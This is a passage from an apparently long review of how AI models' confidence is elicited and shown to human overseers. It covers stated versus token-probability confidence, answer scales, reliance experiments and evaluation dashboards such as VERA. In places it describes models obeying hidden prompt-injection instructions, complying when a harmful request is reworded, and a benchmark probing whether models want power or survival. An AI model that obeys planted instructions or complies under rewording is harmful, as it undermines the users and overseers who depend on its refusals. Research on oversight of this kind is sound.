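| Token probability | Nothing beyond the question | The two tokens of "Cleisthenes" had probabilities of 0.81 and 0.64 | 72% |
| Number | Give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Word | Choose from a list running from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" | Almost certain | Whatever number the researcher assigns to the phrase |
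| Labeled range | Choose from a list running from "almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "almost certain (0.9–1.0)" | Almost certain (0.9–1.0) | 95%, the middle of the range |
| Weighted estimates | Give five estimates, each with a weight | 80, 90, 95, 98 and 99, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 | 92.7% |

The last four forms produce verbalized confidence, which is the probability of being right that a model states in its own output. Token probabilities come from the way a model writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and for an answer of $T$ tokens researchers often take the geometric mean:

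$$c=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The average measures how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely they are to be true. A model that has high confidence in the answer can still give "Cleisthenes" a low probability if it was likely to begin with "The reformer was". Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so an overseer can often get only the model's stated confidence.

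### One estimate or five

Jhang mostly asks for the probability of an event rather than confidence in an answer, and many of the questions have an exact correct value. In the base-rate experiment, where single estimates were almost always right, asking for five weighted estimates raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by about 1 percentage point and Qwen3-8B's by 0.6.

On other tasks, the effect varied by model. In one, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased gpt-oss-120b's average shortfall from 100% by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In another, the models saw a random number before estimating a quantity. Qwen3-8B's single estimates moved 95% as far as the random number did, on a logarithmic scale, but its five-estimate averages moved only 34%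 as far. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure rose from 4% with one estimate to 20% with five.

A later experiment compared four forms of answer on two kinds of problem. One kind was Bayesian, like the flagged transcript. The other tested positive and negative framing. Suppose 60% of people are in group A and 40% in group B, and 45% of A and 40% of B succeed at something. The overall success rate is 43%. The negative version gives the failure rates, 55% and 60%, but still asks for the probability of success. These are the averages for four models, in percentage points:

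| Form of answer | Error on Bayesian problems | Error on framing problems | Gap between positive and negative versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Short calculation, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

The negative version needs an extra subtraction, so the gap may come from arithmetic slips rather than a reaction to negative wording. The calculation eliminated the gap, which fits that explanation. Five weighted estimates seem to do better than one on the framing problems, but the improvement came mainly from Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The other three models' average error rose by 2.8 points.

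The type of calculation a problem requires matters too. In an exploratory test, Jhang gave models a three-line template with a starting probability, an adjustment for the evidence and a final estimate. The template raised GPT-4o mini's error on the framing problems from 13.7 to 28.5 points. It is suited to Bayesian updating rather than the weighted average these problems require.

### Asking for weights and using them

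Asking the model for weights changes what it writes, so its five estimates may change too. A program can then average the same estimates with or without the weights. In the earlier birdwatcher example, the weighted average is 1.925% and the plain average is 2.3%.

To separate the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them, Jhang compared prompts with and without the request, then averaged the weighted answers with and without their weights. On the Bayesian problems, asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points, while using them instead of a plain average lowered it by only 0.05. An experimenter who compared only the two averages would miss nearly all of the harm. The experiment doesn't show why the request made the estimates worse.

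Weights can still be useful when a model provides them. In Jhang's pilot for the base-rate experiment, the plain average of Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates was off by 5.89 points and the weighted average by 0.88. The model may have put most of the weight on the value it had calculated and filled the other lines with less likely values.

Jhang also asked models to commit to one estimate before listing five. On the four short stories mentioned earlier, listing five estimates raised GPT-4o mini's error from 10.9 to 19.3 points, but the error fell to 7.3 when the model committed to one and then listed five in ascending order. In a larger preregistered test with four models, however, committing first changed the average error on Bayesian problems by only 0.17 points, well within the noise.

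The common requirement that probabilities add up to 100% may also make answers somewhat less accurate. When models judged three options of which exactly one was true, their average error was 8.67 points with this requirement and 7.40 points when Jhang dropped it and rescaled the answers afterward. The change did not clearly improve how often the models gave the most likely option the highest probability.

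### Smaller scales

A different answer scale might make models less likely to repeat numbers from the problem, since a model can't answer "90" on a scale from 0 to 13. Jhang's earlier comparison of percentages and counts tested this by also using scales from 0 to 13 and 0 to 15 and converting the answers to percentages. When the problems used percentages, repetition fell from 40 of 128 responses to 1 on the 0–13 scale and 2 on the 0–15 scale, but the average error rose by 6.8 points on both. When the problems used counts, the average error rose by 8.2 and 11.5 points, respectively.

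As with counts, the drop in repetition is partly automatic, because a model can still repeat the hit rate in converted form, as 11.7 out of 13 instead of 90%. When Jhang converted the answers to percentages and looked for ones close to those in the problem, the scale made no detectable difference to how often they appeared.

Smaller scales also add a conversion step, since a model that works out 8.33% must then convert it to about 1.08 out of 13. Jhang names rounding and arithmetic mistakes as possible causes of the extra error but didn't test them. Rounding can't be the whole explanation. Whole numbers on a 13-point scale are 7.7 percentage points apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves an answer by at most 3.8 percentage points.

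The effect of the scale varies by model. In an earlier exploratory test that included scales from 0 to 7 and 0 to 23, Qwen3-8B's error on Bayesian stories fell from 32.9 points on the 100-point scale to 21.3 on the 7-point scale, while Gemma 4 26B's rose from 6.4 to 10.5. On the framing problems, all five models tested did best on the 100-point scale.

Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100, which seems to contradict Jhang. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer a question and rate their confidence. On the 100-point scale, just three values accounted for 78% to 92% of responses from six of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 in 68% of its responses, and 79% of those answers were right. On the 20-point scale, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones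 somewhat better.

Dai and Wang tested whether right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones, which can be true even if every number is too high. But Jhang tested whether the number itself was correct, so every conversion mistake counted. Converting to a 20-point scale is also easier, because each step is exactly five percentage points. Even in Dai and Wang's study, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on an unusual scale from 0 to 73 than on the standard one, and most of the reported numbers were still multiples of five.

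The advantage of the 20-point scale may also come partly from how Dai and Wang measured it. They counted confidence as high if it was above 90% or 95% of the scale, so on a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 counted as high.

### Words, labeled ranges and bare numbers

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 stories that left the answer open. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one. Is it in the yellow case? The model should express uncertainty, but it often didn't:

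| Form of answer | Uncertain response | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence about the stamp | "might be" or "could be" | 14% |
| Answer, or say "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 27% |
| Rate confidence from 1 to 5 | Any score below 5 | 80% |

The 80% figure may overstate the problem. Only a 5 counted as certain, so a 4 would have passed. The rating prompt also asked how confident the model was about the answer without having it write the answer first, so a 5 could mean that the model was sure the question had no definite answer. Still, scores of 5 were hard to change. When Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened 20 internal features linked to uncertainty, they corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences but only 1 of 241 wrongly certain scores. The study covers one model with its reasoning mode off.

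Yoon and colleagues also found that bare numbers made models overconfident. They compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length, with similar models that don't. These are the expected calibration errors on a set of trivia questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Labeled range | Words only | Bare number |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 4.2 | 5.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 12.9 | 9.9 | 19.5 |
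| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 2.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| GLM-4 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 10.4 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 16.3 |

The table omits Qwen3, because its published results for labeled ranges are identical to another model's and may be a copying error.

Labeled ranges automatically reduce some overconfidence because the highest possible answer counts as 95%. This lowers a stated confidence by at most five points, so it can't explain all of R1-Distill-Qwen's 14-point improvement. The labels may also have led the model to choose lower ranges.

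Bare numbers did better than labeled ranges in one respect, separating right answers from wrong ones, for all three reasoning models in the table. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. EXAONE-Deep scored 76% with ranges and 84% with bare numbers. A model that reports 99 when it is right and 91 when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but its numbers still identify the errors. Labeled ranges lose this distinction because both numbers fall in the same range.

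### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts whether an answer is right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the result can depend on where researchers measure the token probability. They tested each of five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability.

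| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 15% | 57% |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 73% | 76% |
| Stated confidence | Same in both comparisons | 70% |

So stated confidence does better than token probability in one comparison and worse in the other, although the answers are identical. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than sampling error could explain. It also changed in 8 when Kim and Kang compared calibration errors instead. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the change. Asking for a short guess probably makes the model more likely to begin with the answer.

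Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, read token probabilities at the point where four models chose an option in multiple-choice tests. The token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 62–80% compared with 51–68%. This agrees with Kim and Kang's result for the prompt that produced the answer. On multiple-choice questions, they also found that where they read the token probability did not change which measure had the higher AUROC.

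Kumaran then showed each model its answer and let it either submit the answer or say "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. An overseer who sees a high number may therefore learn more about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is correct.

Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang supplied answers and asked the models to rate them. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted version of a correct answer with the standard version raised confidence by 11 points. By comparison, the models rated correct answers only about 6 points higher than plausible wrong ones.

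### Missing and unreadable confidence

Sometimes a model gives no usable confidence estimate. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, counted how often this happened in an audit of small open models. After each answer, they asked the model for a decimal between 0 and 1, and a program tried to read the number from the reply.

With one wording of the original question, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the answers on a sentiment test and 42% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. With a wording that contained no explicit instruction, the shares were 99% and 95%. The average over four wordings and five tests was about 66%, even though one wording failed on every test. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the first wording's share on the sentiment test from 0.2% to 32%.

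The audit didn't establish why the MMLU-Pro wording failed. That wording told the model to answer "with only the letter", and the model may have kept following that instruction when asked for its confidence. The audit also allowed only eight tokens for the reply, so a model that began with a sentence might have run out before giving the number. In Kim and Kang's study, some long answers used up the available space before the model could state its confidence.

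More complicated answer forms give models more ways to fail. When Jhang asked Nemotron 3.5 Super for five weighted estimates, the model collapsed them into a single line in 55 of 70 responses. Asking it to commit to one estimate first and then list the others in ascending order reduced this to 5 of 70. This made the responses easier to read, although committing first didn't make them more accurate in the later test. Dai and Wang found that when they requested answers in a range from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers fell well outside it.

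Missing confidence is a different problem from bad calibration. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-4B gave a readable number at least 90% of the time with each of three wordings. Its stated confidence averaged about 94%, but only 16% of its answers were right. Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for 42% of its answers, which leaves 288 of 500 without one. If those are mainly answers the model was unsure about, the remaining 212 will make its confidence look more reliable than it is. An overseer who sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer also needs a rule for answers with no readable confidence.

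### Comparing models

The ranking of two models can reverse if they answer in different forms. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen is better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct in all three forms. But R1-Distill-Qwen's error was 18.4 points with bare numbers, while Qwen2.5-Instruct's was 12.9 points with labeled ranges. If one developer reported the first figure and another reported the second, Qwen2.5-Instruct would look better.

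A fair comparison of models needs the same questions, prompt and form of answer for every model. Even then, the chosen form may suit one model better than another. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B for a number on MMLU-Pro, it answered "100" in more than 98% of cases, so those numbers were almost useless. Its choices from a labeled list, however, varied enough to analyze. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend that researchers test at least two ways of asking and publish the share of readable answers for each combination of model, test and prompt.

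Kim and Kang advise reporting AUROC alongside calibration error, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A developer who plans to use a confidence threshold should set it using the deployed system's prompt and answer format. In Kim and Kang's tests, a rule that accepted answers with a token probability above 50% would have rejected the average answer when its probability was measured after the bare question, but accepted it when measured after the prompt that produced it.

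## How people act on a model's confidence shown in different forms

Software can apply a confidence threshold automatically. Often, though, a person sees the model's confidence and decides whether to accept its answer. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. When there are only two options, such as "harmful" and "harmless", a decision can turn out in four ways:

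| | Person follows the model | Person departs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior. The two can differ because people may have to rely on a system they don't trust.

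The rate at which people agree with a model is also a poor measure of how well they use its verdicts. Suppose a monitor is right about 80 of 100 transcripts, and two reviewers each accept 80 of its verdicts. If one overrides the 20 wrong verdicts and the other overrides 20 right ones, the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second makes only 60. Papantonis and Belle (2023) point out in *Why not both?* that agreement can also be a coincidence, because a person may have reached the same answer without the model. Many experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the model's, then count how often they switch.

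### Percentages and counts in skin cancer screening

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, used this method to compare ways of showing a model's confidence. They asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge 15 images, three of which showed melanoma. Each person gave a verdict, saw the verdict of an image classifier and then decided again. The classifier was right in 12 of the 15 cases. Each person saw one of four displays:

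- no confidence information
- the classifier's raw confidence, such as 82
- a calibrated percentage, such as 72, adjusted to match how often the classifier is right
- calibrated frequencies, such as a statement that the classifier would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign

Only the people who saw frequencies switched more often when the classifier was more confident. Frequencies also reduced false reassurance. When a person and the classifier made the same mistake, the person's confidence rose by 13 points with no confidence information and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with frequencies.

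No display prevented over-reliance. These are the cases in which the person started with the right answer and the classifier was wrong:

| Display | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequencies | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences are well within chance. Across all four displays, people switched in 46 of these 86 cases, or 53%. The study's other counts imply that they also switched in 53% (154 of 289) of the cases in which the classifier was right and they were wrong. So they were no better than chance at telling its good advice from its bad. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% because the classifier was right more often than they were, but they would have reached 80% by always following it.

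People could respond to the classifier's confidence and still follow its mistakes, partly because it was sometimes wrong with high confidence. It called one melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had first judged that case correctly. Its raw confidence in its other two errors was 82% and 64%. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in one of every ten cases to which it assigns 90%, and people can't tell from the confidence alone which case that is.

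Frequencies may have helped because the second count exaggerated differences between cases, rather than because the confidence was expressed in counts. In the example, 51 is about 72% of 72, so the second count is roughly the confidence multiplied by itself. Confidence levels of 60% and 90% would give second counts of about 36 and 81, so anyone who looked mainly at that count saw bigger differences than the percentages showed. A cleaner test would present the confidence as "72 of 100 such verdicts are right." The groups were also small, about a dozen people each.

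### Confidence that gets lost in prose

Chatbots usually show no confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information readers lose this way. The researchers collected answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, along with each model's internal probability that its answer was right. Across the experiments, 301 people read the models' explanations without seeing these probabilities and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

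The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 75% to 78%. People who read the ordinary explanations did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 59% or 60%, and they overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked to cover the range of model confidence. The models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, which may be less than people expect from ordinary use. This can't explain the low AUROCs, because they don't depend on the average level of people's estimates.

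In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident in answers introduced with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model was "sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, whatever the wording. But readers of long explanations (AUROC 54%) were no better at spotting errors than readers who saw a single sentence containing the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" (AUROC 57%). Asking a model to justify its answer at length may therefore make an overseer more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it is correct.

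Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis, so no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

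### Confident wording in four languages

People respond differently to a model's expressions of confidence in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions in English and in the other language, with only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

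The researchers multiplied how often people relied on strongly worded replies by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to a separate set of exam questions were wrong:

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

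For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and less accurate model, the products ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. But Japanese speakers also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging did not make them correspondingly cautious. A developer who tests hedges only on English readers could therefore overestimate how cautious a translation will make people.

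The product of the reliance and error rates is only a rough estimate of risk, because the two rates come from different sets of questions. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which are less common in Japanese. A full estimate would include hedged and plain answers too. Plain answers matter because models rarely express confidence unless asked, and people tend to rely on a bare "The answer is..." even more than on strong wording.

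### Percentages, labels and bubbles

The largest recent comparison of formats found small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or drug dosage. Some saw no indicator, and some saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence in one of four forms: a text label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, or confident or doubtful wording along with source icons. The researchers assigned the confidence level at random, so it was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

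High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Neither this effect nor the overall accuracy ratings differed significantly among the four formats. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with labels than with percentages. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the differences between formats disappeared, while the difference in trust between right and wrong answers was very large.

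The study measured opinions rather than decisions, and each person saw only one example. Someone who sees a single "30%" can't compare it with other cases or learn whether the system's numbers are reliable. A person who reviews hundreds of answers might respond more strongly.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some of whom preferred percentages because they seemed exact. Different users took the figure to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. An overseer who believed this might skip a check that the wording "85% likely to be correct" would have prompted.

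The name of the score may matter less for behavior. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people judged answers from models that interpret images, and saw a numeric score for the quality of each explanation. Calling this score "AI confidence" instead of a more specific name barely changed their accuracy or over-reliance.

Other information can outweigh the model's confidence. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of people's confidence in their own first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated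 with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

### Single estimates and ranges over a week

Most of these experiments last less than an hour. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) followed 51 drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps who could use a scheduling tool for seven days. The tool recommended working hours and estimated earnings from past data. It showed each driver one of four displays: a single weekly estimate, single daily estimates, ranges, or ranges with more cautious wording. The ranges gave average earnings with a bad case and a good case, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles.

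Before using the tool, drivers who saw plain ranges trusted it more than those who saw a single weekly estimate (4.18 against 3.34 on a five-point scale). The cautious wording removed this advantage (average 3.37). During the week and at the end, trust no longer differed significantly between drivers who saw plain ranges and those who saw a single weekly estimate. The first impression a format gives may therefore fade once people can compare the estimates with results, as it did when Warren and colleagues revealed the right answers.

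Drivers who saw daily estimates or cautiously worded ranges reported the lowest trust during the week, but they were significantly more likely to keep relying on the tool than drivers who saw a weekly estimate. The study counted drivers who dropped out as no longer relying on the tool and didn't measure whether following the advice was the right choice, so it can't show which display led to more appropriate reliance. The ranges described how much earnings vary, not how likely the tool was to be right. Some drivers focused on the high end of the range, and any overseer who sees a range of possible outcomes could do the same.

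### A wrong number or a misleading display

People may rely on a model too much because the model is overconfident or because the system presents its confidence poorly. Suppose the monitor gives every flagged transcript a 90% probability of harm, although only 8.33% are harmful. A word, bar or count that conveys the 90% perfectly will still mislead the overseer. On MMLU-Pro, the main small chat models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested were overconfident by 60 to 78 points on average, nearly as much as this monitor.

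Developers can correct such numbers if they have enough cases with known outcomes. With the adjustment Cao and colleagues chose, the classifier's expected calibration error fell from 11 to 6 percentage points on 50 test images. But an adjustment can't add information that the original number lacks. If a model's stated confidence is 95% for every answer, the corrected figure will also be the same for every answer, so it won't help an overseer decide which ones to check.

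The explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, because they left out most of the useful information in the models' internal probabilities. A better display could help in that case. A developer can find out which problem a system has with two tests. The first compares the model's probabilities with outcomes and requires no readers. The second asks readers what probability they took from the display and compares their answers with the model's figure. That figure has to stay fixed in the second test, because asking the model to answer in another form can change its confidence, as it did for Mazzaccara and colleagues.

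Showing a model's confidence accurately doesn't always lead to the best decisions. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which people made more accurate final predictions when the researchers exaggerated the model's confidence, basing the exaggeration on how people react to advice. Exaggeration can compensate for readers who respond too weakly to the model's confidence, but an overseer could not then use the displayed number to estimate how many errors to expect.

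### When showing uncertainty improves decisions

Evidence on whether showing uncertainty improves oversight is mixed. Papantonis and Belle describe a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people and a model were about equally accurate. Showing people the model's prediction and confidence improved their joint accuracy, and adding explanations did not improve it further. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study.

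The benefit of showing a model's confidence depends partly on what people can do when the model is unsure. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 25 as uncertain, of which 13 are right. If a reviewer replaces those 25 with answers that are right half the time, the expected total stays at about 80. If the reviewer can look up the facts and gets 24 of the 25 right, the total rises to 91, even though the display is the same. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were in the first case, since they could recognize doubtful answers but had no better ones.

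Professional overseers may have an advantage because they often know the subject and can examine records or ask a colleague. But 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, so they provide little evidence about how experts would use the same displays. A company that adds confidence scores to its monitor can test how its reviewers use them by mixing in transcripts with known answers and recording each reviewer's verdict before and after the score appears.

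## Evaluation dashboards: grades, averages and access to the detail

An overseer who reviews a monitor's verdicts one at a time can open each transcript and check it. Someone who must approve a whole model can't read thousands of test answers, so they often rely on an evaluation dashboard, a screen that summarizes test results for one or more AI models.

### From single answers to a color

Suppose a company sends a model 200 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refuses 150. In another test, the company hides malicious instructions in web pages, and the model ignores only a quarter of them. A dashboard averages the two results into a cyber resilience score, gives it a weight of 35%, and combines it with scores of 0.90 on three other requirements. The dashboard colors the total green if it is at least 0.70.

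| Level | Result | What a reader can't recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on each answer | Refused or helped | How dangerous the help was |
| Benchmark scores | 0.75 and 0.25 | Which requests the model helped with |
| Requirement score | 0.50 | That one benchmark went much worse than the other |
| Composite score | 0.76 | Which requirement is weak |
| Color | Green | How close the score is to the boundary |

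The overseer sees a green grade for a model that obeys three out of four hidden instructions. The detail still exists, but it helps only if the overseer can get to it. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard this was at the French bank BNP Paribas, where an engineer would run the tests and bring a summary slide to the review meeting. When one reviewer asked why the model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant answers.

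The bank now uses VERA, a dashboard that can score models on 12 technical requirements derived from the EU AI Act. A reviewer can open any score to see the benchmarks behind it and one of the model's answers.

### What the Trust Factor hides

VERA opens with a gauge that shows a composite called the Trust Factor:

$$T=100\,(0.35\,C+0.25\,X+0.20\,P+0.20\,R)$$

$C$ is the score for cyber resilience, $X$ for toxicity, $P$ for privacy and $R$ for robustness, and higher is better for all four. The gauge is orange from 40 to 70 and green above that. These are the calculations for two of the four small open models that Quériaux and colleagues tested:

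| Requirement | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Points | Mistral 7B: score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | 0.375 | 13.13 | 0.500 | 17.50 |
| Toxicity | 0.750 | 18.75 | 0.596 | 14.90 |
| Privacy | 0.728 | 14.56 | 0.728 | 14.56 |
| Robustness | 1.000 | 20.00 | 1.000 | 20.00 |
| Trust Factor | | 66.4 | | 67.0 |

Mistral and Llama have nearly equal totals, although Mistral does better on cyber resilience and Llama on toxicity. Privacy and robustness together contribute the same 34.6 points or so to the totals of all four models. The privacy score comes from scanning 230 made-up banking documents, so it doesn't depend on the model. The robustness score comes from a simple substitute check, because the bank's setup doesn't provide the token probabilities that the proper test needs.

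Those fixed points make it easy for a model to look acceptable. Three of the four models scored below the lower boundary of 0.40 on cyber resilience, but all four gauges are orange. A model with a perfect toxicity score would need only 0.30 on cyber resilience to turn the gauge green (34.56 + 25 + 10.5 = 70.06). A model would fall below 40 only if it averaged about 9% or less on the two requirements that vary.

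Quériaux and colleagues describe the Trust Factor as a navigation aid, not a verdict. Below the gauge, VERA lists the worst requirements first and labels the robustness score as a substitute, but the gauge itself carries no warning. In an internal review before VERA had this label, a reviewer mistook a substitute for a proper measurement.

### Raw files against the dashboard

To test whether VERA helps people read results, Quériaux and colleagues gave ten of the bank's staff a finished evaluation of Mistral 7B. Each person answered six questions from the raw result files and then six matching questions from the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with VERA. Seven people improved and three stayed the same.

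| Task | Correct with raw files | Correct with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Count the verdicts in each band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rank a requirement by weakness | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Find which benchmarks produced a score | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Read a score and its confidence interval | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Find one of the model's answers | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Count the coverage | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

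The files contain scores but no bands, so people had to compare every score with the boundaries before they could count verdicts. VERA had already made those comparisons. The files were more convenient for checking coverage, which meant counting the benchmarks that had run, because the log lists each benchmark on its own line while VERA groups them by requirement.

The design makes the overall gain hard to interpret. Everyone used the files first, so practice may have helped them with the dashboard. The researchers prepared two sets of questions and meant to balance them, but several people dropped out, and eight of the ten who finished had the same set with the files. If that set was harder, VERA would look better than it is. Links in the dashboard questions also opened a view that was already filtered, which could have saved time, but the fall in the median time per question from 56 to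 30 seconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers. The tenth got one question right in each condition and gave up on most of the others. The study therefore offers no evidence that VERA helps the compliance and risk staff it was built for. It also tested reading rather than decisions to approve a model.

The fall in coverage counts could be due to chance, since a change from 7 to 3 among ten people is not significant (p = 0.289). It can't be due to practice, which would have favored the dashboard. Of the six differences, only the improvement in counting verdicts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, an overseer who loses track of coverage may not notice that an important score rests on a single test.

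### Average and worst-case scores

That happens on another public dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the index, which grades models on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Readers have to expand the loss-of-control row to learn that its grade comes from one set of forced-choice questions about matters such as whether the model wants power or survival.

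The index uses 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. The researchers vary each item in four ways, for example by rewording it or asking the model to reconsider its answer. They also place it in a realistic scenario with background documents. Higher scores indicate greater safety, and readers can switch between two ways of combining the scores.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in the scenario and in three of the four variations, but complies in the other. The average view averages the variations first and then averages the result with the scenario, so the request scores 87.5 out of 100. The worst-case view keeps only the lowest score, which is 0. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for item $i$ in version $j$, the worst-case score over $N$ items is

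$$W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j s_{ij}$$

Across 18 models, the worst-case score was 14.8 to 36.6 points below the average. Three models with almost identical averages turned out to be quite different:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

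The worst-case score can't exceed the average, because it is the lowest of several scores, and random variation lowers it further. If a model refused every version of every request with a probability of 90%, regardless of wording, its average would be 90 but its worst-case score would be about 59 ($0.9^5$). The published drops don't separate this effect from real sensitivity to wording. A person who compared 96 rewritten items with the originals found that 17% no longer tested the same harm, and some of the lowest scores may come from such items.

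The average is closer to how often a model fails over a mix of requests. The worst case is more relevant when a user keeps rephrasing a dangerous request until the model complies, whether because of the wording or by luck.

Even the worst-case view averages over items and benchmarks. In that view, Google's models got a B− for weapons risks. Their score of 60.9 averages 97.2 on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for harm, and 24.6 on SOSBench, which contains requests for help specific enough to use in practice.

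### A slider for capability

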